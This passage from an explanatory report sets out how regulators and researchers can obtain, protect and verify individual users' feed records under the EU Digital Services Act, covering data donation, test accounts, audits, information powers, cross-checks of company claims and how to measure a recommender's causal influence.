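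| Actions taken | Watch time, likes, skips, searches | How did she respond? |
| Inferred attributes | Interests, age and other guesses, with the dates the system made them | What did the company assume about her? |
| Controls used | Buttons, limits and settings, and which setting was in force in each session | What did she ask for, and did the app comply? |
| Experiment group | The version of each A/B test she was in, with dates | Which version of the system produced this feed? |
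| Changes over time | The fields above over months | Which changed first, her behaviour or the feed? |

The exposure log lists the items a person was shown. It should identify each video so that a reviewer can watch it, because the company's topic labels may be poor. In Meta's study, the company's existing screening tools, designed to catch rule-breaking, could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive content the researchers were interested in. A log can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news platform's own logs, reports that logged exposure does not include everything people were exposed to and that clicks are an incomplete measure of attention.

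Companies are least likely to have kept records of the items considered but not shown, because there are so many. If the invented app considers 1,000 videos each time it picks ten, it rejects 9,900 a day for each user, or 99 billion a day in all. It would be unreasonable to store them all, but keeping the fifty highest-ranked rejected videos for a small sample of users would show whether the app had cooking videos available for this woman and how close they came to being shown.

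Inferred attributes can be hard to read even when the company hands them over. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms usually build profiles for prediction, as strings of numbers inside a model, not as descriptions that anyone could check. A list such as "fitness, recipes, travel" may therefore be only the readable part of the profile, and the investigator should ask whether the ranking uses that list at all.

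The record of controls should include what the app did as well as what the user chose. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case brought against Meta by the Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom, on which an Amsterdam court ruled in October 2025. The organisation argued that Facebook and Instagram switched people who had chosen a feed without profiling back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between its sections. A log containing only "user chose the non-profiled feed on 3 May" would not have shown the switch back.

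The experiment group matters because two people with identical histories can get different feeds on the same day. If the woman's dieting videos jumped from 5% to 40% of her feed in the week she entered a trial, the trial is a more likely cause than a change in her tastes. These fields don't record how she felt, so a study of harm would still have to ask people how they felt, as Meta did, and link their answers to their records.

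### Four ways to get individual records

| Source | What it misses | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extract from the platform | Use of other apps, people's feelings, anything the company didn't record or left out | People who deleted their accounts or never had one |
| Data donation | Rejected candidates, experiment groups, older history, whatever donors remove | People who distrust the study, can't manage the download or have quit the app |
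| Panel with tracking software | Rejected candidates, inferred attributes, experiment groups | People who don't want software watching them, and most children |
| Test accounts | Real habits, friends and histories | Every real person |

Only an extract from the platform could contain all seven fields for any user the authority chooses, but the company prepares it, so the authority has to check it against another source. The data that platforms share with researchers can have large gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that Instagram showed during the 2024 US presidential election and TikTok showed during the 2025 German election. They then looked for those posts in the interfaces that the two companies provide for researchers. Up to about half of the posts were missing, and up to about 83% of the details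 that came with them. For one Instagram post, the company sent 236 pieces of information to the user's browser but made only 100 available through its interface for researchers' software. The test accounts followed mainly political content, and both companies have since changed what they share. The interfaces also cover public posts, not personal feeds, so an authority's extract might be more or less complete.

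Data donation lets investigators get data about individual users without depending on the company's goodwill. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of their data and a right to take it to another service. In a donation study, users download that copy and give it to investigators. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the files that three platforms provided at the end of 2024. YouTube gave the watch history for the whole life of the account, TikTok usually for about six months, and Instagram for two weeks at most. None included the time people spent each day or the reasons they saw particular adverts. TikTok and Instagram listed inferred interests, but YouTube did not.

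Karnam and colleagues checked the downloaded files by running automated accounts, logging everything the accounts did, and comparing the logs with the files. TikTok's files matched the logs completely and YouTube's almost completely, but Instagram's left out the reels the accounts had watched. An investigator relying on such a file could conclude that a woman had seen hardly any dieting videos when she had watched many of them as reels.

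Many people who agree to donate their data never do. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked over 900 German Facebook users for two data packages. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded. People who trusted Facebook were less likely to complete the donation, and people who trusted researchers were more likely to. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok, researchers invited 1,590 survey respondents. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never came back, leaving about one in seven of those invited.

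People who drop out may differ from those who stay in the very respect being studied. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) examines what happens when donors can delete parts of their record before submitting it. It is decent to offer this choice, but a woman ashamed of her dieting videos might delete exactly those. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) covers only people who were active on TikTok at the time, so it misses anyone who had already left because they found the app unbearable. As a partial remedy, *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends also giving everyone a questionnaire, so that researchers can compare donors with people who answered the questions but did not donate their data. This does not help with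 people who refuse both.

Members of a consenting panel install software that records what appears on their screens. It can follow them from one app to another more easily than a platform can, and it shows whether the woman went looking for dieting videos elsewhere. But it records only what the system displays, not how the system works. It may also record messages from friends who never agreed to take part, and panel members who know they are being recorded may behave better than usual.

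Test accounts involve no real person's data, and investigators can change their behaviour one step at a time, so they are well suited to the thermometer test. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), researchers had TikTok accounts respond to mental-health videos in different ways. These responses affected the accounts' feeds more than their first searches did. Accounts that avoided the topic were shown much less of it, but they still received potentially harmful videos.

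These accounts can't show how many people have such a feed. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents its results as an upper limit on what the system can serve under simple rules of behaviour, not an estimate of what real users see. Unlike a person, a script that finishes every dieting video never gets bored or distracted. The platform may also block the accounts. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers planned 1,120 accounts but got only 826 running because of verification failures.

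An authority can combine the sources, using each for what it does well. Test accounts could show that the invented app can fill 60% of a feed with dieting content, and donated data could show that this has happened to some real people. Only the platform's records could show that it has happened to 100,000 people.

### When the overseer becomes a threat

An authority that could read everyone's feed could itself threaten their autonomy. Viewing records can suggest that someone is pregnant, in debt, losing their faith or thinking of leaving a husband, perhaps before they have told anyone. People who think officials might see this will avoid some videos, including ones they need, which counts as a loss under the options standard. The records also show when a person is vulnerable and what kinds of content influence them, which would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

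The company already has these data, but giving the state a copy creates new risks. A state can arrest people, refuse them benefits or turn down their visas, and they can't close their account with it as they can with a company. Data that one government collects to protect people from feeds will still be there for the next government, which may want to use them for something else. Each additional copy also gives thieves another place to steal the data from.

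Inferences make the problem worse because they can be wrong. The man who declined betting tips may still carry the label "gambling" in the company's files, and it would harm him if it reached an official handling his benefits or the custody of his children. Liu and colleagues argue that privacy concerns what someone may infer and who may see the inference, as well as how the data are stored. In *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, 47 master's students obtained their own data from large platforms and listed what the companies had inferred about them. Their most frequent request about data was to be able to delete it, including inferences drawn from it. A government database would hold another copy that they couldn't delete.

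Refusing all access to individual records also harms people. If nobody outside the company can examine the records, nobody outside can identify the 100,000 people with dieting feeds, and privacy protects the company from being held accountable by its users. Asking every user for consent doesn't solve this, because those who refuse may be the ones being harmed.

The authority can resolve much of the conflict by separating individual records from identities. To find out how many people get such a feed and whether the controls help them, investigators have to follow individuals over time, but they don't need to know who those people are. They need a name only when someone complains about her own feed, and she can then consent to their looking at her data. Some of the conflict remains, because a detailed enough record can identify a person even without a name.

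### Safeguards and what they cost

The safeguards work best in a particular order, because each one reduces what the later ones have to protect. Each one also removes some evidence.

Investigators should begin with a written question, such as "How many users got more than half of their feed on dieting for at least a month, and did pressing 'not interested' reduce it?" To answer that, they need topics, dates and button presses, but not messages, locations or contacts. Data chosen this way will miss anything the question doesn't cover, such as any adverts for slimming pills shown to the same users. The authority can widen the question later if it records the reason.

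Next, the authority should take a sample. A random 1% of the invented app's users is 100,000 people, about 1,000 of whom would have the dieting feed, and the records of the other 9.9 million would stay where they are. A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. Like a daily review of recommendations, a random sample of users can miss rare harms. If the app were pushing videos about self-harm to 200 people, a 1% sample would contain about two of them. The company could search all its users for such cases and add them to the sample, but the authority would then be relying on the company's search.

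The company should then replace names and account numbers with codes (pseudonyms). A viewing history can still identify the viewer, for instance if someone watches every clip from one village football club and one primary school. Investigators can reduce that risk by rounding times to the hour and places to the region, but the rounded times would hide a burst of gripping clips just after a reminder to stop.

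Pseudonyms also make it harder to connect records. Meta's research interface replaces the identifiers of posts and their creators, so Bekavac and Mayer could not directly match the interface's records with the posts their test accounts had seen. They had to use a slower process that included checking doubtful cases by hand. In a study that combines feeds with survey answers, an independent body could hold the key that connects the two. The students' study collected no demographic data because its researchers thought the risk of identifying someone outweighed the benefit. They didn't need such data, but an authority without it could not tell whether thirteen-year-olds fared worse than adults.

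A secure environment is a computer system in which investigators can analyse records but not take them away. It protects people well against leaks and against staff looking at records out of curiosity. It also slows the work, and if the company runs the system, it may be able to follow the investigation as it develops. Limits on use can make a study impractical. Bekavac and Mayer encountered limits as low as about 1,000 requests a week. If each request returned one person's record, collecting a sample of 100,000 would take almost two years.

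Before any result leaves that system, someone should check that it can't identify anybody. A common method is to hide any number based on fewer than, say, ten people. The checker also has to compare tables. If one table covers 41 users in a small town and another covers the 40 of them who are not disabled, subtracting one from the other reveals the viewing habits of the one disabled user. These checks remove the smallest groups from the published results, and the worst cases may be among them. The authority can publish "fewer than ten" or merge several towns, so readers at least learn that the cases exist.

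The authority should delete the individual records on a date it sets at the start. If it deletes them too early, it can't defend its findings when the company challenges them in court, nobody else can check the work, and it can't follow the same people for longer. A reasonable date is the end of any appeal. The authority can keep its question, its analysis code and the checked results indefinitely, since none of them describes an identifiable person.

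### What the EU's rules on researcher access name

The most detailed official list of data about individual people is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025. It sets the conditions on which the largest platforms and search engines must share non-public data with vetted researchers under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers apply through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. The European Commission and the coordinators have separate powers to demand data for their own supervision.

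Recital 13 lists examples of data researchers can request about individual users, including profile information, networks of relationships, and "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories", meaning the items users were shown and the actions they took. It also lists comments and other interactions, data used to personalise recommendations, data on advert targeting and profiling, and the results of A/B tests. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these need not be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't listed.

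The recital doesn't mention items considered but not shown, or a log of the controls each person used. It also doesn't specify whether A/B test results would include each person's test group. Because the list contains only "current examples", a researcher could still ask for all three, but would have to justify the request without support from the recital's wording.

The conditions closely match the safeguards above. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent from relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must use the data to study systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them, and show that the data are necessary and proportionate to that purpose. For personal data, they also need a legal basis under the GDPR, such as a task in the public interest, and some evidence that they have assessed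 the risks to the people concerned.

The coordinator in the country where the platform is established then decides how the researchers will get the data, taking into account how long they plan to keep it and how they will destroy it. The coordinator can require a secure environment, in which case the operator has to give each researcher an individual login, limit them to the data in the request and keep logs of access. The operator also has to provide enough computing power for the project, which helps prevent a secure system from being too slow to use.

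A platform can't add its own rules on handling personal data, or restrict standard analysis tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request mentions them. Commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, but they don't automatically justify refusing it. A platform can also ask for the request to be changed because it doesn't have the data. The coordinator must then consider whether the platform has supported this claim with evidence and whether the data will remain unavailable. A company may well be able to show that it never stored rejected candidates, so an authority that wants to examine them next year should get the company to start recording them for a sample of users now.

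## Getting the information and checking that it is true

The company behind the invented app holds nearly all the records described so far and has reasons to present some of them favorably. An authority needs the legal power to obtain each record and a way to check it without relying on the company's claims.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act provides most of the powers, but its strictest duties apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users there. The invented app has 10 million. Unless it grew past the threshold, it would not have to publish risk reports, hire auditors or share data with researchers, and a national regulator would supervise it under the Act's ordinary rules. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission had placed 28 services in the stricter category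 by the end of August 2026. The Commission included ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, so officials who oversee AI assistants will have to wait for the kind of documents that already exist for feeds.

### What companies publish

An official can begin with the yearly risk reports and audits that very large services must publish, since these are available without a request. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the reports released in late 2026 in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They caution that the reports show only how a company measures up against the risks listed in the Act, not whether it keeps its users safe.

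Figures in these reports often lack a total to compare them with. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of it if the true total were 80 million videos, but only about a tenth if it were 750 million. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, a claim that outsiders can't check as worded. An official could ask Meta which settings it changed, when, and what happened to teenagers' use afterwards.

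Comparing a company's reports from one year to the next can reveal more than reading either alone. In 2026 Snapchat added the risks of under-13s getting onto the service and of criminals recruiting children, and Google added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A new entry may mean that the problem is new, that the company has only just noticed it, or that official guidance made it hard to leave out. It is useful to ask when staff first raised the problem. Tech Policy Press, which published the comparison, has built a free library of the reports that an AI assistant can search, with page references. The search matches exact words, so looking for "compulsive use" will miss a passage on "excessive screen time", and an empty result doesn't prove that a company ignored a risk.

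### What the auditors checked

Article 37 of the Act requires very large services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the first audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. Its most useful comparison concerns the duty to let users choose between recommender options and change their choice.

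EY, which audited YouTube, wrote that it had inspected recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the user's choice influenced the system's main parameters. This is a version of the thermometer test and a better check than reading the settings page, but EY's report didn't measure how strong the influence was. On the invented app, an auditor looking for influence on the score would find it, because one press of "not interested" lowers the next dieting video's score from 0.85 to 0.75, even though the video stays at the top of the list.

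EY reported that Facebook users could easily reach the setting and could select and change their preferred option at any time. This finding is close to the wording of the duty, but it doesn't show what the setting does. EY's report on Instagram was nearly identical, though the two services work differently and attract different people.

KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it couldn't determine whether choosing an option had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion, and the other services received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues suspect that companies get worse results from auditors who admit the limits of their evidence than from auditors who make unsupported claims. They may be right, but YouTube may also have kept better records than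 TikTok. Readers can't tell from the published reports, because the detailed procedures are in confidential annexes. For an authority, KPMG's admission is the most useful sentence in the four reports because it identifies the record to ask for, a complete log of changes.

The checks on children's ages were weaker. The Act bans adverts based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and for Facebook, EY accepted the user's stated age as the test. A thirteen-year-old who gave 1990 as her year of birth would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it didn't give the method or an error rate.

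The problem arose partly because the auditors followed a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing. It calls for auditors to inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some steps themselves. These methods suit a ledger, which stays the same unless somebody changes it, but a recommender continually retrains on new data. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also create simulated users and record how the system responds to them. They have a professional interest in this kind of testing because they do it themselves, but the gap they identify is real.

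The audited company also pays the auditor, who may be lenient to win the contract again next year. Researchers call this risk "audit capture". Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms, state-funded auditors and deliberately adversarial audits as alternatives that have had little attention. Paid auditors can still give bad ratings. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and again in 2026, and rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe sites. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks. The Commission receives the audit and has to decide whether to act on it.

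### Questions a company has to answer

Article 67 lets the Commission ask a company for information by a simple request, which the company may decline, or by a formal decision, which it must answer. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, and the Act expressly includes auditors among them. The Commission could therefore ask EY how it tested YouTube's options and how much the results changed.

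The penalty for false answers works only when an answer can be shown to be false. Officials can check the answer to "What was the weight on 'not interested' for adult users on 3 March, and who last changed it?" against the change log, but nobody could disprove a yes to "Does your system respect users' preferences?" Officials should also ask the company to say when it doesn't know, because otherwise it may present a guess as fact when a record is missing.

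According to the Bulgarian regulator, the Communications Regulation Commission, Article 40 also requires very large services to give regulators the data they need to monitor compliance. The services must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. It helps to ask for the explanation before the data, then check whether the two match. If the company explains that "not interested" reduces similar videos for 30 days, the exposure logs of people who pressed it should show a drop lasting about that long.

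When the answers point to a breach, the case moves slowly. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary of the Act, lists the stages: requests for information, a formal investigation, a preliminary finding, and a final decision that can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A company can end the process early by offering binding commitments. The Commission opened its first case against X in 2023, reached a preliminary finding in July 2024 and imposed a fine in December 2025. An authority that needs to stop a harm within months will want to gather its evidence well before it opens a case.

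### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can look for things that an authority doesn't have the staff to look for. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to public data, such as posts and likes, and the platform decides who qualifies. For non-public data, such as what individual users saw, national regulators must first vet them under Article 40(4).

The dispute over public data has gone furthest at X. The Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, which concerned its blue tick, its archive of adverts and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) adds that the access X did offer was equivalent to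 a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month.

The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released a redacted copy as evidence of European censorship. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Commission regards more than two months as an undue delay and says a platform can't make access depend on payment, a university post or being in the EU. Researchers who meet the conditions may also collect public pages automatically (scraping) without asking the platform first. They can use this data, which the company didn't prepare, to check what the company supplies.

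Researchers have also gone to court to get data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, free access to its public data until the end of June to study risks around the Hungarian election. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who were on the winning side, say the ruling confirms that researchers can sue a platform where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue.

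On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X promised to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data, to process applications faster, and to provide generous volumes of data for free. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, notes that the Commission disclosed little about how the new vetting will work. He also cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, in which X had not granted anyone direct access. The tracker may understate how often X grants access, because people with a grievance are more likely to submit their emails, but the 4.7% figure is hardly better.

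EUobserver reported on 24 October 2025 that the Commission had preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach as well, for not giving researchers adequate access to data. A Czech news report of 6 November 2026, ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, still listed the finding on TikTok as preliminary.

Regulators granted no vetted-researcher requests for non-public data in 2026, at least up to mid-September. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May, all under assessment (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In June the Irish law firm Matheson wrote, in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, that Ireland's regulator had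 not yet used its power to order a platform to hand over data. On 16 September Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference keynote by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had approved no requests. They may have approved some since then.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for data on paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and heard on 19 February 2026 that they had failed on five of seven counts. They hadn't justified the data and time periods well enough, or shown that they met the security requirements. They also hadn't proved that they were university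 researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority that decided the case. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but its opinion was not binding.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the first day. They also say regulators lack resources. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), the Irish regulator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the Commission's list, and is now responsible for ChatGPT too. Strict vetting is justified because the data can expose people's private lives. But in Ireland, where most of the platforms have their EU base, companies had not yet received any orders to share such data, so the first year gives little evidence of whether they will cooperate.

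Applicants also have to ask for records they can't see. The data catalogues that platforms publish should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. An authority with its own powers under Article 40 doesn't need to wait for any of this, and it could help researchers by publishing the names of the datasets it has found.

### Inspections and continuous monitoring

The Commission's stronger powers are for cases where it doubts the answers it has received or fears that records will disappear. Article 68 lets it interview anyone who agrees to talk. Under Article 69 it can enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require explanations of the company's IT systems, algorithms and handling of data. It can bring outside experts, which helps because few officials can read ranking code. A surprise visit is most useful for obtaining internal messages and drafts.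 It is less useful for examining the ranking system, which runs on servers that may be in another country and needs the company's own engineers to operate it.

Article 72 suits a feed better. It allows the Commission to monitor a service over time, to order access to its databases and algorithms with explanations of both, and to make the company keep documents. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered it to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. Such an order takes the authority very little work, and without it an investigator may find that the company did not keep its settings from earlier in the year.

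### Powers in other laws

| Law | What the authority can obtain | Main gap for judging a feed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | A yearly, independently audited description of how the biggest "gatekeeper" companies profile consumers, with a public overview | It covers the profile, not how the ranking uses it |
| UK Online Safety Act | Documents, interviews, expert reports, entry to premises, and live demonstrations of algorithms for the regulator, Ofcom | The duties behind these powers concern illegal content and children, not adults' autonomy |
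| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | A filing from services that can sway public opinion, with the type of algorithm, its use and the company's self-assessment | The company assesses itself, and the same rules tell it to promote officially favoured values |
| United States | Whatever a federal agency orders or a court compels in a lawsuit | No general duty to assess a feed or explain it to a regulator |

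Ofcom's power to watch a system at work is the power most worth copying, because a company can polish a document more easily than a demonstration. British researchers are less well placed. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports an expert group's conclusion that they still face significant barriers to getting the data they need. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), Boutopoulou, the lead author of the group's report, asks who will be able to establish independently whether Meta's new limits for teenagers work. Meta agreed to those limits in its American settlement, and the British government expects similar protection for users in the UK.

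American lawsuits can expose internal documents that no regulator has seen, but they tend to end early. According to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, TikTok avoided a trial in September by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to restrict teenagers' use. A settlement can bring quick changes for users, but then nobody tests the state's evidence in open court.

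### Checking what the company says

A company's information can be wrong because the company falsified it or, probably more often, because of honest faults, such as a logging tool that skips one format or an engineer who describes last year's version. The same checks find both. Victor Alamercery, who works on the Digital Services Act at the Commission, says "triangulation" is needed because platforms themselves produce the information about the risks of their services (Alliancy, *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, 2026).

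The exposure log should come first, since so much else depends on it. Suppose 200 users of the invented app let investigators record their screens for a week. The authority tells the company to set aside the logs of 5,000 users, including those 200, and to hand over a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code computed from their contents that changes if anyone alters them. Once it has the fingerprint, the authority names the 200 logs it wants to open, and the other 4,800 stay closed. The company can't pick out those 200 logs and alter them beforehand, because it doesn't yet know which ones investigators will check.

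At 100 videos a day, the 200 week-long logs should list 140,000 videos. If 7,000 are missing and spread evenly across topics, the likely cause is a technical fault. If 6,000 of them are dieting videos, the company has to explain why.

Donated downloads are a weaker check than screen recordings, because the company produces both the downloads and the logs they are compared with. If both come from the same faulty database, they will contain the same errors. Test accounts avoid this problem, since investigators know exactly what each account did. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have repeated the system's errors.

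If investigators compare 1,000 randomly chosen items with the log and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of finding no errors in 1,000 items would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. A random sample can still miss errors that affect only a small group, so investigators should add a separate check on users who have complained.

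#### Rerunning a past ranking

Inspectors can have the company rescore past requests and compare the results with the log, but only if the company kept the candidates for each request, the user information given to the model, and the version of the model and weights used at the time. A fingerprint of the file, taken when each version went live, lets inspectors confirm that the company is running the same file.

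For the woman with the dieting and cooking videos, the disclosed formula scores the dieting video 0.85 and the cooking video 0.63, so the dieting video should come first. If the log shows the cooking video first, something outside the formula changed the order. It might be a boost for subscribers, a trial she was in, or a rule against repeating a topic, and the company should be able to say which. The log is unlikely to match the formula every time, because some systems deliberately add a little random variation. Inspectors should run the same request several times on the same version to see how much variation is normal before they treat a mismatch as suspicious.

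Once the rerun reproduces the original list, inspectors can change one input, such as adding a press of "not interested", and see how the list changes. No user sees the result, so inspectors can easily test a hundred different changes. But the rerun shows only the next list, not what the user would have done with it or how the model would have learned from their response.

#### Documents and engineers

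Companies describe the same system to regulators, advertisers, investors and courts, and the descriptions should agree. If a company tells a regulator that it can't tell when teenagers are unhappy, and its sales team tells advertisers that it can, one of the statements is false. Alamercery suggests using advert archives, transparency reports and court documents to compare such descriptions. Officials could also check a company's claims about what it removes against the Commission's public database, which holds more than 45 billion individual moderation decisions.

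Authorities can also use dates to check a company's explanation. The company behind the invented app might say it raised the weight on finishing a clip because users had asked for better recommendations, and cite a survey as evidence. If the change log records the increase on 3 March and the survey took place in May, the survey can't have been the reason.

Engineers can often quickly explain things that would take a long time to find in the files. An interviewer will learn more by asking about a specific log entry than by asking how the system works in general. For example, the interviewer could ask who requested the 3 March increase and what result would have stopped it, then put the same questions to the product and safety teams separately and compare their answers. Staff may hold back because they fear for their jobs, especially with a company lawyer in the room, and many know only one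 part of the system. Their answers can help investigators decide where to look next, but shouldn't be the only support for a finding.

### A system that changed during the study

These checks can all succeed and still mislead if the system changes during the measurement. This happened in a well-known experiment that Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, ran with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. They randomly moved some consenting Facebook users to a feed in date order and left others on the usual ranking. Users with the date-ordered feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking appeared to protect against misinformation.

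Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the experiment did not test Facebook's usual ranking. After the election, Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and these reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw. The experiment still shows how the two feeds differed in those months, because users were randomly assigned to them. It doesn't show that Facebook's ranking limits misinformation in an ordinary year, though readers could easily have thought it did.

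The emergency itself explains the changes, so there is no need to assume that Facebook meant to influence the study. An authority can't sensibly forbid a company to respond to an emergency during an experiment, but it can require the company to report every change to the ranking, with the date and the groups affected, so that analysts can look at the weeks before and after each change separately. Keeping a small group on the earlier version of the ranking would give a cleaner comparison, but in an election crisis that could mean knowingly showing that group more false claims.

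Companies change their systems in ordinary weeks too. Solarova and colleagues studied a feature in which TikTok explained its recommendations, but it had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper. An audit of last year's system may describe something that no longer exists, and no regulator has enough staff to examine every version. A regulator can order the company to save a complete copy of the model, the weights and the list of running trials each week, and then choose three of the 52 copies at random at the end of the year. Inspectors would only have to check three versions, and the company couldn't know in advance which three.

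## Measuring how far the system changes what people choose

Once inspectors know which version of a system ran on which dates, they can ask how much it changed what people did. A company may answer with the share of viewing that began with a recommendation. Even if that share were 95% on the invented app, it would be very weak evidence of influence, because the feed is the first thing users see and many of them would have found some of the same clips without it.

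An authority needs to know the difference between what people choose under the system and what the same people would choose under a stated alternative. Nobody can observe both for one person, because someone who spent the evening with a ranked feed can't also have spent it without one. Investigators therefore compare groups that are as alike as possible, and study designs differ mainly in how they form those groups.

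In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the recommended viewing on Netflix the recommendations cause. They modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 films and series. Users to whom the system had recommended a title were much more likely to watch it than average users who hadn't seen the recommendation. About 51% of that gap arose because the system picked people who were already inclined to watch the title. Another 42% arose because a recommendation has more effect on those people than on others, and the remaining 7% was the effect a recommendation has on any user. Attributing all recommended viewing to the system would overstate its influence by a factor of at least two.

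### Compared with what?

The alternative can change the size of the answer and even its direction. Suppose the authority wants to know how the invented app's feed affects the number of betting clips people watch, and somehow knows what the same users would do in four situations (all figures invented):

| What the app offers | Betting clips watched per user per week | Effect of the current feed |
|---|---|---|
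| The current feed | 7 | |
| Clips from followed accounts, newest first | 9 | −2 |
| The current feed with watch time taken out of the formula | 4 | +3 |
| No feed, only a search box | 1 | +6 |

The company could truthfully say that its feed cuts betting clips by two a week compared with a date-ordered feed, while a campaigner using a different baseline could truthfully say that it adds six. The date-ordered feed shows the most betting clips because tipsters post many times a day. Similarly, in the 2020 Facebook experiment, people with a date-ordered feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

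Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to estimate how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender. Viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everybody (the effect of personalisation), and by 4% if it went back to the kind of personalised system it used ten years earlier (the effect of a decade of engineering). None of these estimates shows what people would watch without recommendations, since a random list still puts some titles in front of them. Zielnicki and colleagues also decline to say precisely how much users gain, because more viewing can have several causes that matter differently to the viewer.

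Experiments in which people leave a service can give different results from experiments that only reorder its feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced users' political polarisation, whereas switching to a date-ordered feed in 2020 had no detectable effect. The deactivation result includes the effects of whatever people did with the time they got back, such as reading a newspaper or opening another app.

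An authority should therefore write down what it will compare the system with before it sees any results. If the complaint is about one feature, the best comparison is usually the same system without that feature, because it isolates the effect of what the company would have to change. A date-ordered feed is a sensible second comparison in the EU, where the largest platforms already have to offer a feed without profiling. Comparing with no feed at all is the best guide to the feed's total influence, but nobody is likely to order a platform to remove its feed.

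### Four ways to make the comparison

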